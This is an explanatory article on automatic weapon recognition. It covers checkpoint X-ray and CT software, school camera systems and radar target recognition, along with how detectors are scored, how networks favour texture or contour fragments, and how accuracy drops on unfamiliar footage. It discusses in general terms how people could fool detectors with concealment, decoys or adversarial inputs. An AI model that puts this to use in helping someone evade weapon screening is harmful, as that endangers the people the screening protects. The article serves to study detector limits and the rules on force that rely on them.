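# Can automatic weapon recognition be deceived? Detectors, concealment, decoys and rules on the use of force

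## What weapon detectors do and which decisions depend on them

Automatic weapon recognition uses software to find weapons in images or other sensor data. The software, called a detector, takes in data such as an X-ray image of a suitcase, a frame of camera footage or a radar image of open country. It marks where it finds a weapon and gives each finding a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A finding whose score passes a fixed threshold raises an alarm. A weapon that raises no alarm is a miss (a false negative), and an alarm where there is no weapon is a false alarm (a false positive).

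Engineers train a modern weapon detector on many images in which people have marked the weapons, rather than writing a definition of a gun into it. The detector learns to respond to whatever patterns distinguish the marked regions from the rest of the images, which may not be the patterns a person would use.

### Checkpoints, cameras and military sensors

Airports and other guarded entrances scan bags with X-rays, often by computed tomography (CT), which combines many X-ray views into a three-dimensional image. Software can then search the image for guns, knives and other banned objects. Such software is still new in European airports. By late July 2026, the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026), which evaluates security equipment, listed detection software from only two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, both added that year. People walk through body scanners, which use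 millimetre waves to reveal both metallic and non-metallic objects, according to the National Academies' *Airport Passenger Screening Using Millimeter Wave Machines* (2017). *Travel Tips*, from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), explains that the officer sees only a mark on a generic outline of a person, not a picture of the passenger. An alarm may lead to a pat-down.

Camera systems search ordinary security footage for guns in plain view. Omnilert, which sells such a system to American schools, says its software scans video for shapes, contours and context consistent with someone brandishing a firearm, then sends a snapshot to a human reviewer. These systems cannot detect a gun under a jacket. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* recounts the shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, where a student fired ten shots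 in 17 seconds and killed a 16-year-old. Omnilert's system was running, but the gun never came into view of a camera connected to it. A competitor, ZeroEyes, told the magazine that it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". The total includes fakes, and a good replica looks like a real gun on camera.

Armed forces look for larger things from further away, chiefly vehicles and missile launchers. They use automatic target recognition (ATR), software that labels objects in sensor data as types of target. Much of the research on ATR uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path and works in nearly all weather, day or night. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic design, in which the software first discards large stretches of background, then separates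 likely targets from natural clutter, and finally assigns each target a type. The best-known test collection, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s and holds 14,557 radar images covering ten types of target. *SAR-RAG* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) notes that different military vehicles may look indistinguishable in such images, so checking the software's labels by eye is not much help.

The consequences of an error depend on who reviews an alarm before anyone acts on it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires a screener to look at every picture of a cabin bag from an ordinary X-ray machine. Where the airport uses explosive-detection equipment, software may analyse the picture instead, and the screener must then resolve each alarm. Smiths Detection advertises its certification as clearing the way for "alarm-only screening". At the review centre for the ZeroEyes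 camera system, screens likewise stay blank until the software finds a gun, a spokesperson told Undark. Under both arrangements, a reviewer can correct a false alarm but has no chance to notice a threat that the software missed.

The correction can also come too late. In Baltimore in 2025, software flagged a 16-year-old's bag of chips as a possible weapon. A school officer reviewed the alert and found no threat, but the principal had already called the police. They pointed guns at the boy and handcuffed him (Ray and Boitey, 2026, *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns*).

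Some weapons strike without a person reviewing the target first. In a 2019 discussion paper on target profiles for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, Richard Moyes gives examples already in service: anti-armour munitions that respond to the heat-shape of a vehicle, torpedoes that respond to a ship's sound, and missile-defence systems that respond to a radar signature. A commander decides where and for how long such a weapon operates. Within those limits, it can strike whenever its sensor data match a stored profile.

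### Scoring a detector

Suppose a developer tests a detector on ten photographs, five with one gun each and five with none. The detector makes six findings, at most one per photograph, and the table ranks them by confidence. In each row, precision is the share of findings up to that point that are guns, and recall is the share of the five guns found by then.

| Confidence score | What is really there | Precision so far | Recall so far |
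|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | gun | 100% | 20% |
| 0.90 | gun | 100% | 40% |
| 0.80 | umbrella | 67% | 40% |
| 0.70 | gun | 75% | 60% |
| 0.60 | telephone | 60% | 60% |
| 0.40 | gun | 67% | 80% |

The detector does not detect the fifth gun at any score. With the threshold at 0.75, it raises alarms for two guns and the umbrella, which makes three misses and one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 leaves only the fifth gun undetected but adds a false alarm for the telephone. No setting removes both kinds of error, so someone has to choose which kind to accept. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the detection standards for US airport equipment set both a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate.

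Average precision (AP) compresses the whole table into one number. Henderson and Ferrari (2016), in *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision*, define it as the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, after filling in the dips. In this small case that comes to the same thing as taking the precision at each gun found, counting zero for the gun never found, and averaging over all five:

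(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5 = 0.68

The detector has an AP of 68 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. If it also detected knives, with an AP of 52, its mean average precision (mAP), the mean AP across object classes, would be 60.

For a finding to count as right in real tests, the box that the detector draws must also overlap the true outline box sufficiently. By convention, the area the boxes share must exceed half of the area they cover together. The camera detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reached an mAP of 94.3 under this requirement and 69.6 on an average that includes stricter ones. At its reported operating point, it had a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 90.2%, so it missed about one weapon in ten. About four-fifths of the 2,191 test images contained a weapon, a far higher share than in a school corridor, and this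 raises the measured precision.

Average precision (AP) is useful for comparing detectors but less useful to a guard, because it summarizes performance over every possible threshold and the guard's detector runs at only one.

### Three sources of error

Some errors are ordinary mistakes on images similar to those the detector learned from. A sleeve might cover half a pistol, or a drill might look like a gun from a certain angle. Developers measure these errors on held-out images, which they set aside before training and usually take from the same collection as the training images. Strictly, a held-out test measures only errors of this kind.

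Distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it processes in use, is a separate problem. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) presents a study with a current example. Customs and police report seizing more loose gun parts relative to complete guns, along with a marked rise in guns made with newer materials such as carbon-infused polymers, partly because of 3D printing. The new materials have different densities and so look different in an X-ray scanner, while images of gun parts for training are scarce and costly to collect. In radar, Zhou and colleagues report that models trained under standard conditions often do worse when the viewing angle, the vehicle's configuration or the sensor setting changes, although scores on MSTAR itself are close to the maximum. For cameras, much of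 the evidence is missing. *AI-Based Weapon Detection for Security Surveillance*, a review of 101 papers from 2016 to 2025, reports mAP values from about 70 to 99 but limited real-world validation.

In deliberate deception, someone changes what the sensor records because a detector will process it. The aim may be a miss, as when a person conceals a gun, or a false alarm, usually caused with a decoy, which is an object made to pass for a weapon or a military vehicle. A more technical form is the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually by optimisation against a model, until the model errs.

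The line between deception and distribution shift is not always clear. A smuggler who splits a gun into parts may be trying to fool scanners or may only want smaller parcels. The distinction matters because new training images can correct for a shift, such as guns with polymer frames, at least until the next one, while a smuggler might respond to the retrained detector by changing methods.

A good score on held-out images is weak evidence that a detector resists deception. If each test image containing a weapon scores 1 when the detector raises an alarm and 0 when it does not, recall is the average score. But a person hiding a gun wants a way of carrying or altering it that scores 0, so the figure that matters is the *minimum* over the options open to them. Recall can be 0.99 while that minimum is 0, because a few zeros barely change an average over thousands of images, and the test set may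 not include the relevant options at all.

In the test on ten photographs, for example, the detector found four of the five guns at its lowest threshold. Someone who works out why it missed the fifth, and can reproduce the cause, will present every gun that way. The detector's recall against that person is zero, even though its recall on the test photographs is still 80%.

This does not make the ordinary score worthless. Most people who pass a camera or a checkpoint are not trying to fool anything, and for them it is the right place to start. It also gives a rough ceiling on performance against a competent deceiver, who can always fall back on carrying the weapon in the ordinary way and so need never do worse than that. What it does not supply is a floor. How far below the ceiling a detector falls depends on how much the deceiver knows about it and on which alterations are feasible with real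 objects, and a held-out test measures neither. Zhou and colleagues accordingly list accuracy, generalisation and robustness as separate things to evaluate, with adversarial changes and electronic jamming under robustness. (They also put changes of pose and radar noise there, so their categories do not line up exactly with the ones used here.)

### Rules that depend on a detected weapon

A weapon-only rule permits force only where a detector has found a weapon. Roughly similar proposals come up in the debate over autonomous weapons, which states conduct partly in a group of governmental experts whose work the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) follows. The rule is attractive because weapons such as rifles and tanks have a physical shape, while a sensor cannot measure hostile intent. The organisation Article 36 also doubts that any outward marker of being a combatant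 would be reliable, since people take up that role and leave it.

The rule comes in two versions. One directs force at the weapon, as when a defence system shoots down an incoming missile or a munition destroys a launcher. People may still die, such as the crew of a tank, but the rule does not select them as targets. The other version directs force at the person carrying the weapon. An armed robot permitted to fire on anyone holding a rifle would follow this version exactly. Police who answer a school's gun alarm do not follow it, because they are supposed to judge for themselves, but the alarm has already led them to expect someone with a gun.

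If the rule targets weapons, a correct detection establishes most of what the rule requires, though not whether, for example, a launcher stands next to a hospital. If the rule targets people, a correct detection leaves open the harder question of whether force against the person is justified. A perfect detector would flag both a hunter with a rifle and an armed soldier who is trying to surrender, and force against either could still be wrong. The consequences of false alarms also differ. When weapons are the target, a false alarm may waste a missile on a decoy or destroy a civilian lorry. When people are the target, it directs force at an unarmed person, such as someone carrying an umbrella.

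Article 36 uses the term "target profile" for the set of conditions that a sensor can register and under which a system applies force. A profile is "always only an approximation of intent". A common anti-personnel mine has a very crude profile, a weight of more than 10 kg, which fits a soldier but also a child or a goat. With a narrower profile, a system hits fewer wrong targets but misses more of the right ones, which is the same trade-off as between false alarms and misses in a detector.

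The mine's profile would be imperfect even if nobody knew about it. A weapon-only rule has a further problem, because people will know, or guess, what it responds to. Those who carry weapons then gain if the detector misses them. An army gains when its opponent fires missiles at decoys. Under the version aimed at people, someone who wants to harm a third party gains by making that person look armed. The paper describes a related danger in weapons that hold fire when they detect a protective emblem such as the red cross. Once people know that the emblem stops an attack, its status is at risk. A detector's accuracy in testing therefore doesn't settle whether a rule on the use of force can rely on it when the people affected have reason to deceive it.

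## How a weapon's shape reaches the classifier and how it is recognised

A weapon detector works from a sensor's record of an object, and the physics of the sensor determines which of the object's properties that record includes. The software cannot recognise a property that the sensor did not record, so changing that property does not help to deceive it.

### What each sensor measures

An X-ray machine measures how much of a beam gets through a bag. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, start from the standard law for this. A beam that enters a uniform object with intensity I0 comes out with intensity

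I = I0 · exp(−μx)

where x is the thickness of the object and μ is its attenuation coefficient, which depends on density and atomic composition. Paint and surface pattern barely affect either quantity. An X-ray image therefore carries material, thickness and outline, but almost no surface texture.

When the beam crosses two objects in turn, the exponents add:

I = I0 · exp(−(μ1x1 + μ2x2))

Suppose a wrench has an exponent μx of 2 and a laptop lying over it has an exponent of 1. The wrench alone would let through 14% of the beam, the laptop alone 37%, and the two together 5%. A single object with an exponent of 3 would also let through 5%, so the reading at that point does not show how many objects the beam crossed. Both objects' outlines appear in one flat picture and run into each other where they cross.

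More measurements recover some of what the flat picture loses. A dual-energy machine uses two X-ray energies. Attenuation changes with energy by different amounts in different materials, so the machine can use the two readings to roughly identify what the beam went through and colour the image accordingly. In the baggage images used in *CNNs* (Williamson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2020), blue stands for metal, orange for organic material and green for a mixture. The images also show each bag from several directions, which helps because a pistol that is edge-on in one view may lie flat in another. Objects that overlap in a flat picture usually appear separately in a computed tomography image.

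Body scanners emit millimetre waves, which pass through most clothing and reflect off skin and objects held against it. The scanner measures the strength and phase of the returning waves and uses them to compute an image of the surface. Because the wavelengths are up to about a centimetre, the image can show the outline of a pistol but not its small parts. Flat surfaces reflect these waves somewhat like mirrors, so a surface that faces away from the receiver may return very little.

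A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, and the contrast in its images comes mainly from differences in temperature. A cold pistol in a warm hand stands out, but its outline fades as the metal warms up. Printed patterns and most colours do not appear in the image.

In a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image, a tank appears as a cluster of bright points with no filled-in outline. Its flat armour plates reflect most of the energy away from the radar, while corners where plates meet can send it straight back. When the radar passes on a different heading, other corners face it and the cluster changes. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, list this sensitivity to viewing geometry among the main difficulties for recognition software, together with speckle, a grainy noise typical of radar images, and a shortage of labelled examples. Adding strong reflections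 near the vehicle can also change the pattern.

Researchers have also tried to detect metal objects with ordinary Wi-Fi signals. The receiver measures how a signal's strength and phase change as it passes through or bounces off objects in its path. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 cm, more than half the length of a typical pistol, so the signal carries almost no detail of the weapon's outline. A classifier has to rely on the overall disturbance of the signal, which a metal object with a very different shape might also cause.

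### A pistol in pixels

An ordinary camera preserves outline, colour and texture together, but only as finely as its pixels allow. At distance d, a camera with a field of view of angle θ covers a strip of scene 2d·tan(θ/2) wide. Take a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, and a person 20 m away holding a 20 cm pistol side-on:

- width of the scene: 2 × 20 m × tan 30° = 23.1 m
- pixels per metre: 1,920 / 23.1 = 83
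- length of the pistol: 0.2 m × 83 = 17 pixels

If the camera is only 320 pixels wide, the pistol spans about 3 pixels. It spans even fewer when it points at the camera, because only the muzzle end is visible. That end is perhaps 3 cm across and spans two or three pixels even at the higher resolution. Movement also blurs the image. If the hand moves at 2 m per second during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, the pistol is blurred by 5 or 6 pixels, about a third of its length.

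Actual test images are mostly easier than this. *CCTV-Gun* (Yellapragada, Li and colleagues, 2023) assembled security-camera images from three collections and measured the handguns in them. The handguns averaged 47 pixels in staged scenes 1,920 pixels wide, 25 in staged scenes 512 pixels wide, and 16 in footage of real robberies and shootings 320 pixels wide. If those figures are lengths, and if the cameras had the same 60° lens as in the example, a 20 cm pistol would have been about 7 m away in the first collection and about 3.5 m away in the other two. These are distances across a room or a shop counter, so a camera watching a car park has a harder task.

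Even at close range, the hand holding a pistol may hide much of its outline. Yellapragada and colleagues report that only the barrel is visible in many of the crime images. At this size, a barrel is a thin rectangle, like many other objects in the background.

### From image to alarm

Most detectors in this field use a convolutional neural network (CNN) to turn pixels into features, which are numbers that measure how strongly a pattern is present at each place. The network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies each number in the filter by the pixel beneath it and adds the products. One filter might give a high value wherever a dark area meets a light one along a vertical line. The next layer applies its own filters to those results, and so on through dozens of layers. Early layers represent edges and boundaries, as Williamson and colleagues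 explain, and later ones represent more abstract parts.

The map of features usually gets smaller from layer to layer. In a common design, each cell of the last map covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so the pistol from the example shares a cell with a sleeve and some wall. Many detectors make this worse by first shrinking the whole frame. Reducing it from 1,920 to 640 pixels across turns a 17-pixel pistol into one of about 6 pixels. One response is to use feature pyramids, which also make predictions from the finer maps.

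Next the detector needs candidate boxes, which mark places where an object might be. Early systems ran the classifier separately on every window in the image, around ten thousand of them according to *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues, 2020). Later designs avoid most of that work. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN uses a small network to propose promising regions and classifies only those. A one-stage detector such as YOLO lays a grid over the image and predicts boxes and scores for all the cells in a single pass, which is faster. DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of its input to every other part, to predict a whole set of objects at once.

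Each candidate then receives a score for each class. The scores look like probabilities, but they cover only the classes in the network's training labels. Williamson and colleagues, for example, trained networks to sort X-ray images into five families: assault rifles, revolvers, self-loading pistols, shotguns and sub-machine guns. Every image was supposed to contain one of the five. Such a network has no "none of these" class, so it would label a power drill as some sort of gun. Detectors meant for real use add a background class, but how well it works depends on the variety of harmless objects in the training images.

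One pistol usually produces several overlapping boxes, so the software removes duplicates. The usual method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount. For example, if two boxes are each 20 pixels wide and 10 high, and one is 5 pixels to the right of the other, they share 150 pixels and together cover 250, an overlap of 0.6. If the limit is 0.5, the software deletes the box with the lower score. Two pistols held very close together can therefore be reported as one. DETR does not use non-maximum suppression. The software then compares the scores of the remaining boxes with a threshold and raises an alarm for those above it.

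Training decides what all those filters respond to. A computer runs the detector on labelled images, calculates a penalty for its errors, and adjusts the numbers in the network to make the penalty smaller. Liu and colleagues write the penalty, or loss, as a weighted sum:

L = L_cls + λ · L_loc

L_cls is the classification loss, usually −ln(p), where p is the network's score for the correct class. If the network gives a real pistol a score of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and at a score of 0.1 it is 2.3, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. L_loc is the location loss, which grows as the predicted box departs from the box a person drew. The factor λ sets the weight of the location loss relative to the classification loss.

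This formula has no term for shape. A network can lower the loss by using a pistol's outline, but also by using the sheen of black metal or the corridor where all the pistols were filmed. It takes experiments to find out which patterns the network depends on.

### Shape, texture and pieces of contour

In the best-known experiment on shape and texture, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. The 1,280 pictures covered 16 categories, including knives. The researchers showed them to people for 300 milliseconds each, and to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The score is the share of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the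 shape or the texture.

| Who or what classified the pictures | Answers that match the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 after training on repainted photographs | 81% |

For the last row, the team had repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The same architecture, trained on these images, relied mostly on shape. The preference for texture therefore came from the training images, not from a fixed limit of the network. Texture is often enough to classify ordinary photographs, so training on them does little to make a network learn anything else. In one test, a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its five best guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but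 for only 10% of repainted ones.

Geirhos and colleagues also used the networks in an object detector. Training on repainted photographs alone barely changed the detector's mean average precision, which went from 70.7 to 70.6. Training on a mixture of repainted and ordinary photographs, then briefly on ordinary ones alone, raised it to 75.1. This suggests that a detector gains from using both shape and texture, not from replacing one with the other.

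In the same year, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) removed texture altogether in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They showed two networks 40 black silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses from 1,000 possible labels. VGG-19 got 20 right and AlexNet 15. On 40 plain outline drawings, which people named without trouble, VGG-19 got two right and AlexNet one. Colour still influenced the guesses even when it carried no information. A black silhouette of a cannon got the right label, but the guesses for a red one included "fire engine".

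The wrong answers for the silhouette of an electric guitar included a shovel, a hatchet and an assault rifle. Such errors led Baker and colleagues to suspect that the networks responded to short stretches of contour regardless of how they fitted together. To test this, they cut up six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly and rearranged the parts. VGG-19 still had the right label among its answers for five of the six, while people who saw the rearranged shapes for one second named only 23% of them. When the team instead kept each overall shape but gave it a fine sawtooth edge, people had no difficulty recognising the shapes, but the network failed. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, again concludes that such networks use local contour but show no sign of using global shape.

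The claim about texture has held up less well. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the elephant skin in a picture like the cat's covers the background as well as the animal, so the texture takes up more area than the shape. The patches of "texture" also contained bits of contour. The people in the 2018 experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

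Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, rather than making two compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 by 6 grid, which breaks up the parts as well as the whole, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. Most of the pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which raises the starting accuracy but should matter less for the comparison between cues. The results agree rather well with those for the rearranged silhouettes, in that putting large pieces in the wrong order does much less harm than breaking them up.

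A second critique, made by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, is that the shape score depends only on the ratio of correct shape answers to correct texture answers. A network that gets the shape right in 8% of pictures and the texture right in 2% has the same score as one with 80% and 20%. They also found that people often disagreed about which texture the 2018 pictures contained. With cleaner pictures and a measure based on how highly the network ranks the right label, they put ResNet-50's preference for texture at 0.49, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference. By their calculation, the older test gives 0.77.

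Burgert and colleagues report that vision transformers, and recent CNNs with modern training, depend much less on intact local contours than the networks of 2018 did. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others from the first layer on, so distant parts of an object can affect each other early. Among the CNNs, a ResNet-50 trained by a current recipe kept 62% of its accuracy under the 6 by 6 shuffle, up from 28%. The MobileNet and EfficientNet families, which engineers designed to use little computing power, still depended heavily on local contour. This matters for cameras that have to run the recognition software themselves. Yellapragada and colleagues mention one gun detector whose developers chose a MobileNet for a similar reason and accepted lower accuracy.

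Multimodal models, which process text and images together, lean further towards shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) ran the 2018 pictures through a range of these models and mostly found shape scores between 53% and 74%, above ResNet-50's 22% but still far below people's scores. By changing only the prompt, they moved one model's score between 49% and 72%, and they found it easier to push models towards texture than towards shape. These figures come from the test that Burgert and Kim criticise, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. But Kim and colleagues also found a consistent preference for shape in OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on pairs of images and captions, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of an image classifier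 shifts it from texture towards shape.

None of these experiments tested a weapon detector, and they carry over to weapons only in part. X-ray images have hardly any texture, so a detector has to use material and contour. Distant camera views have little texture or contour. The experiments used pictures a couple of hundred pixels across in which the object was large, whereas a 17-pixel pistol has no visible surface or detailed edge. The reliance on pieces of contour seems the finding most likely to transfer. If it does, a detector may respond to something like a barrel joined to a grip even if the rest of the gun is missing, and a small change to an edge can matter more than it would to a person. How much of this remains in current detectors probably varies by product, since the newer results depend so much on architecture and training.

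### The body around the gun

The person holding a gun covers many pixels even when the gun covers few. In the three collections of CCTV-Gun, the average person is five to seven times as large as the average handgun. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues built a detector that uses this.

Their system starts with OpenPose, which estimates the position of 25 points on each person's body. The system uses the elbow and wrist positions to estimate where the hand is, then crops the image to that area. A network classifies the cropped image as containing a handgun or not. In the fuller version, a second network processes a stick figure of the person's posture, and the system combines the two results. It uses only the half of the stick figure that belongs to the hand being classified, because otherwise an empty hand and an armed one on the same person would have the same posture data.

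The team tested both versions on 300 images from YouTube videos of shooting practice and on 300 from the Monash collection of staged security footage, which had played no part in training. Converted into approximate counts, the results at a threshold of 0.5 were:

| Test images | Handguns present | Hand only: found / false alarms | Hand and posture: found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 297 | 219 / 6 | 249 / 22 |
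| Monash | 300 | 61 / 2 | 101 / 11 |

Average precision rose from 79.1 to 83.9 on the first set and from 24.7 to 34.7 on the second. Some of the extra guns detected were almost completely covered by a hand or too blurred to make out. Posture also remained useful at a distance. When the researchers shrank the YouTube images to half size, the average precision of YOLOv3, which uses only the gun's appearance, fell from 61.4 to 46.9, while the combined system's rose slightly.

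But false alarms nearly quadrupled on the first set. In one example, a person's posture and an ordinary object in the right hand were enough to trigger a detection. The test also understates the problem, because nearly every image contained a gun. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues name phones, keys and wallets as likely sources of error in real use. People hold out their arms for many reasons, and someone taking a photograph with both hands may stand much like someone aiming a pistol. Posture also gives the system less information when a person carries a gun low beside the leg, and because the system examines only hands, it cannot find a gun in a waistband or on a table.

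Networks can also learn from context that nobody meant to supply. Baker and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu, Xie and Yuille in which networks classified photographs at better than chance from the background alone, after the researchers had removed the object. The same can easily happen with weapon datasets. The largest part of CCTV-Gun, for example, comes from just three camera positions. A detector trained on those images could lower its loss by learning features of the three backgrounds, which would help only on test images from the same cameras.

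### When the outline is not enough

Suppose a detector had none of these weaknesses and used the whole outline as well as a person does. It would still compute its score from the image alone, so two objects that produce the same image must get the same score. Imagine 100 camera frames that look alike at the available resolution, 30 of them showing real pistols and 70 showing toys. The most accurate score any classifier could give is 0.3 for every frame. A threshold below 0.3 would produce 70 false alarms, and a threshold above it would miss all 30 pistols. More training images or a larger network would not change this.

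A better sensor can help by separating objects that look the same to a weaker one. In the camera example, the 1 cm coloured tip that marks many toy guns spans less than one pixel at 20 m, but it would be obvious from 2 m. X-rays easily distinguish a steel pistol from a hollow plastic copy, since both μ and x differ, but they do less well with a metal replica of the right weight. No measurement of a kitchen knife can show whether it is being taken to a picnic or a stabbing, because the knife is the same in both cases.

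What counts as a weapon also depends partly on how people label the images. One of the collections in CCTV-Gun came with knives and shotguns already marked. Yellapragada and colleagues were interested in handguns, so they treated both as background and listed them among the similar objects that might confuse a detector. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means that a detector trained on these images is penalised for flagging a shotgun.

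Other weapons lack the usual outline. A gun in pieces, a home-made one or a new design may not resemble anything labelled as a weapon in the training data. On a battlefield, a pickup truck carrying fighters has the same outline as any other pickup truck. Williamson and colleagues also built an assumption about material into their software, which first finds the densest patch of metal in the bag and crops the image around it. This step suits the complete, largely metal firearms in their data better than it suits a mostly plastic weapon.

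Developers can label more kinds of object as weapons, but each addition has its own harmless lookalikes. A detector that responds to any short metal tube with a handle would flag some home-made guns, but also many torches and bicycle pumps.

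## How accurate detectors are when nobody is deceiving them

Whether a detector mistakes a torch for a pistol, or misses the pistol, depends heavily on how closely the images it processes resemble its training images. Tests with a different camera or scanner are therefore a better guide to everyday accuracy than tests on held-out images from the same source as the training images.

### Familiar and unfamiliar footage

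The CCTV-Gun benchmark of 2023 tests handgun detectors both ways. It combines staged scenes from the Monash collection (2,857 images) and a mock attack (3,294) with footage of real robberies and shootings (1,616). Yellapragada and colleagues trained five detectors on these images. Three were versions of Faster R-CNN with different feature-extraction networks. The other two were Deformable DETR and DetectoRS, which processes the image features twice.

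In one set of tests, each detector was trained on part of a collection and tested on held-out images from the same collection. In the other, it was trained on two collections and tested on all of the third. The table gives the range of average precision (AP) across the five detectors.

| Test images | Handguns, familiar collection | Handguns, unfamiliar collection | People, familiar collection | People, unfamiliar collection |
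|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monash, staged | 86.8–91.7 | 47.8–61.2 | 93.5–96.8 | 89.8–95.8 |
| Mock attack, staged | 36.5–48.9 | 15.9–27.3 | 80.0–86.0 | 83.1–88.2 |
| Real crimes | 43.4–57.4 | 3.7–11.7 | 86.5–89.5 | 16.0–64.4 |

The unfamiliar columns roughly match the situation of a shop that installs a ready-made detector, since the software has never processed images from the shop's cameras. In those columns, the best detector had an AP of 11.7 on real crimes. A detector could get that score by finding about 12% of the guns with no false alarms, or by finding more guns but raising many false alarms, and neither would be much use to a guard.

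The detectors located people about as well in unfamiliar staged scenes as in familiar ones. In unfamiliar crime footage, however, they often failed to locate even people, who are much larger than handguns. Much of the collapse in accuracy therefore comes from the footage's low resolution and poor lighting, which detectors trained on clear images handle poorly.

Detectors that had trained on other frames from the same footage did better on it, which suggests that the guns are not simply invisible. But those scores may overstate how well the detectors recognise guns. The team took two frames per second from 74 videos, and frames half a second apart are nearly identical. If frames from one robbery ended up in both the training and the test images, a detector could score well by recognising the robber's clothes or the shop counter.

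Staged footage was also poor preparation for real footage. The team took detectors already trained on both staged collections, trained them further on crime footage, and compared them with detectors that had started from COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs. The additional staged training lowered handgun AP on crime footage for four of the five detectors and made no difference to the fifth. The best detector's AP fell from 57.4 to 47.5.

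The high scores on the Monash scenes hardly reflect false alarms in harmless scenes, because only 5 of the 2,857 images contain no handgun. On the 29 test images that contained lookalikes such as mobile phones, AP was between 67.8 and 73.8, about 20 points lower than on the whole test set. The mock-attack collection is closer to ordinary use in this respect, because about two-thirds of its images have no handgun and many show torches, knives or larger guns. No detector reached 50 on it, even after training on the same three cameras. Yellapragada and colleagues suggest the lookalikes and the small number of handguns to learn from as possible reasons.

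Collections also differ in which places and weapons they cover. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) points out that public weapon datasets contain few Indian scenes and concentrate on guns and knives, although blunt weapons also matter in India. The paper adds 15 scenes filmed with a smartphone to a public collection. These give a detector a third class of weapon to learn, but 15 scenes are a small sample of India's streets.

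A more recent method improves on the results for real crimes, though on an easier task. In *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) first classify a whole video clip as containing a gun or not. A YOLO detector then searches for the gun's position only in clips classified as containing one. The classifier starts from a network trained on general photographs and learns from about 10,000 images with guns and as many without. It then uses a second network to combine information across frames, since a gun that is blurred in one frame may be recognisable in another.

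On real shooting footage from the source that CCTV-Gun also used, six existing video classifiers had accuracies between 65% and 85%. The best version of the new classifier reached 92%. It found 96% of the clips with guns, and 89% of the clips it flagged contained one. Those percentages match a test of 50 clips in which it found 25 of 26 guns and raised 3 false alarms on the other 24 clips. The split the paper describes would leave only 25 clips for testing, so the count is uncertain. With so few clips, one more miss would lower the detection rate by four points. The team also tried nine versions, with accuracies from 66% to 92%, so the best result on such a small test is probably partly luck.

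The 92% is not comparable with the 11.7 from CCTV-Gun, because Das and colleagues trained on clips from the same collection as the test clips, and accuracy on whole clips does not measure how well the method locates the gun. They tested the complete method, including locating the gun, only on staged footage. There, skipping the clips classified as gun-free raised AP from 81.2 to 85.7 and cut processing time by about a third. How well the method would work on crime footage from an unfamiliar source is unknown.

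Three false alarms in 24 clips is a rate of 12.5%. If the software divides a camera's footage into one-minute clips, it checks 1,440 a day. At that rate it would raise 180 false alarms, assuming that ordinary footage is as confusing as the gun-free clips in the test.

### A different scanner

X-ray detectors have an easier task in some ways, because the bag is close to the sensor and the scanner controls the beam. But scanners differ in resolution, viewing geometry and the colours they assign to materials. Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether a detector trained on one manufacturer's machine would work on another's. One set of images came from a Smiths Detection scanner and showed cabin bags that the researchers had packed. The other came from Nuctech scanners in a metro system.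 The results for their strongest detector, a Faster R-CNN, were:

| Scanner in training | Scanner in testing | Firearms, AP | Knives, AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiths | Smiths | 91 | 85 |
| Nuctech | Nuctech | 91 | 81 |
| Smiths | Nuctech | 89 | 80 |
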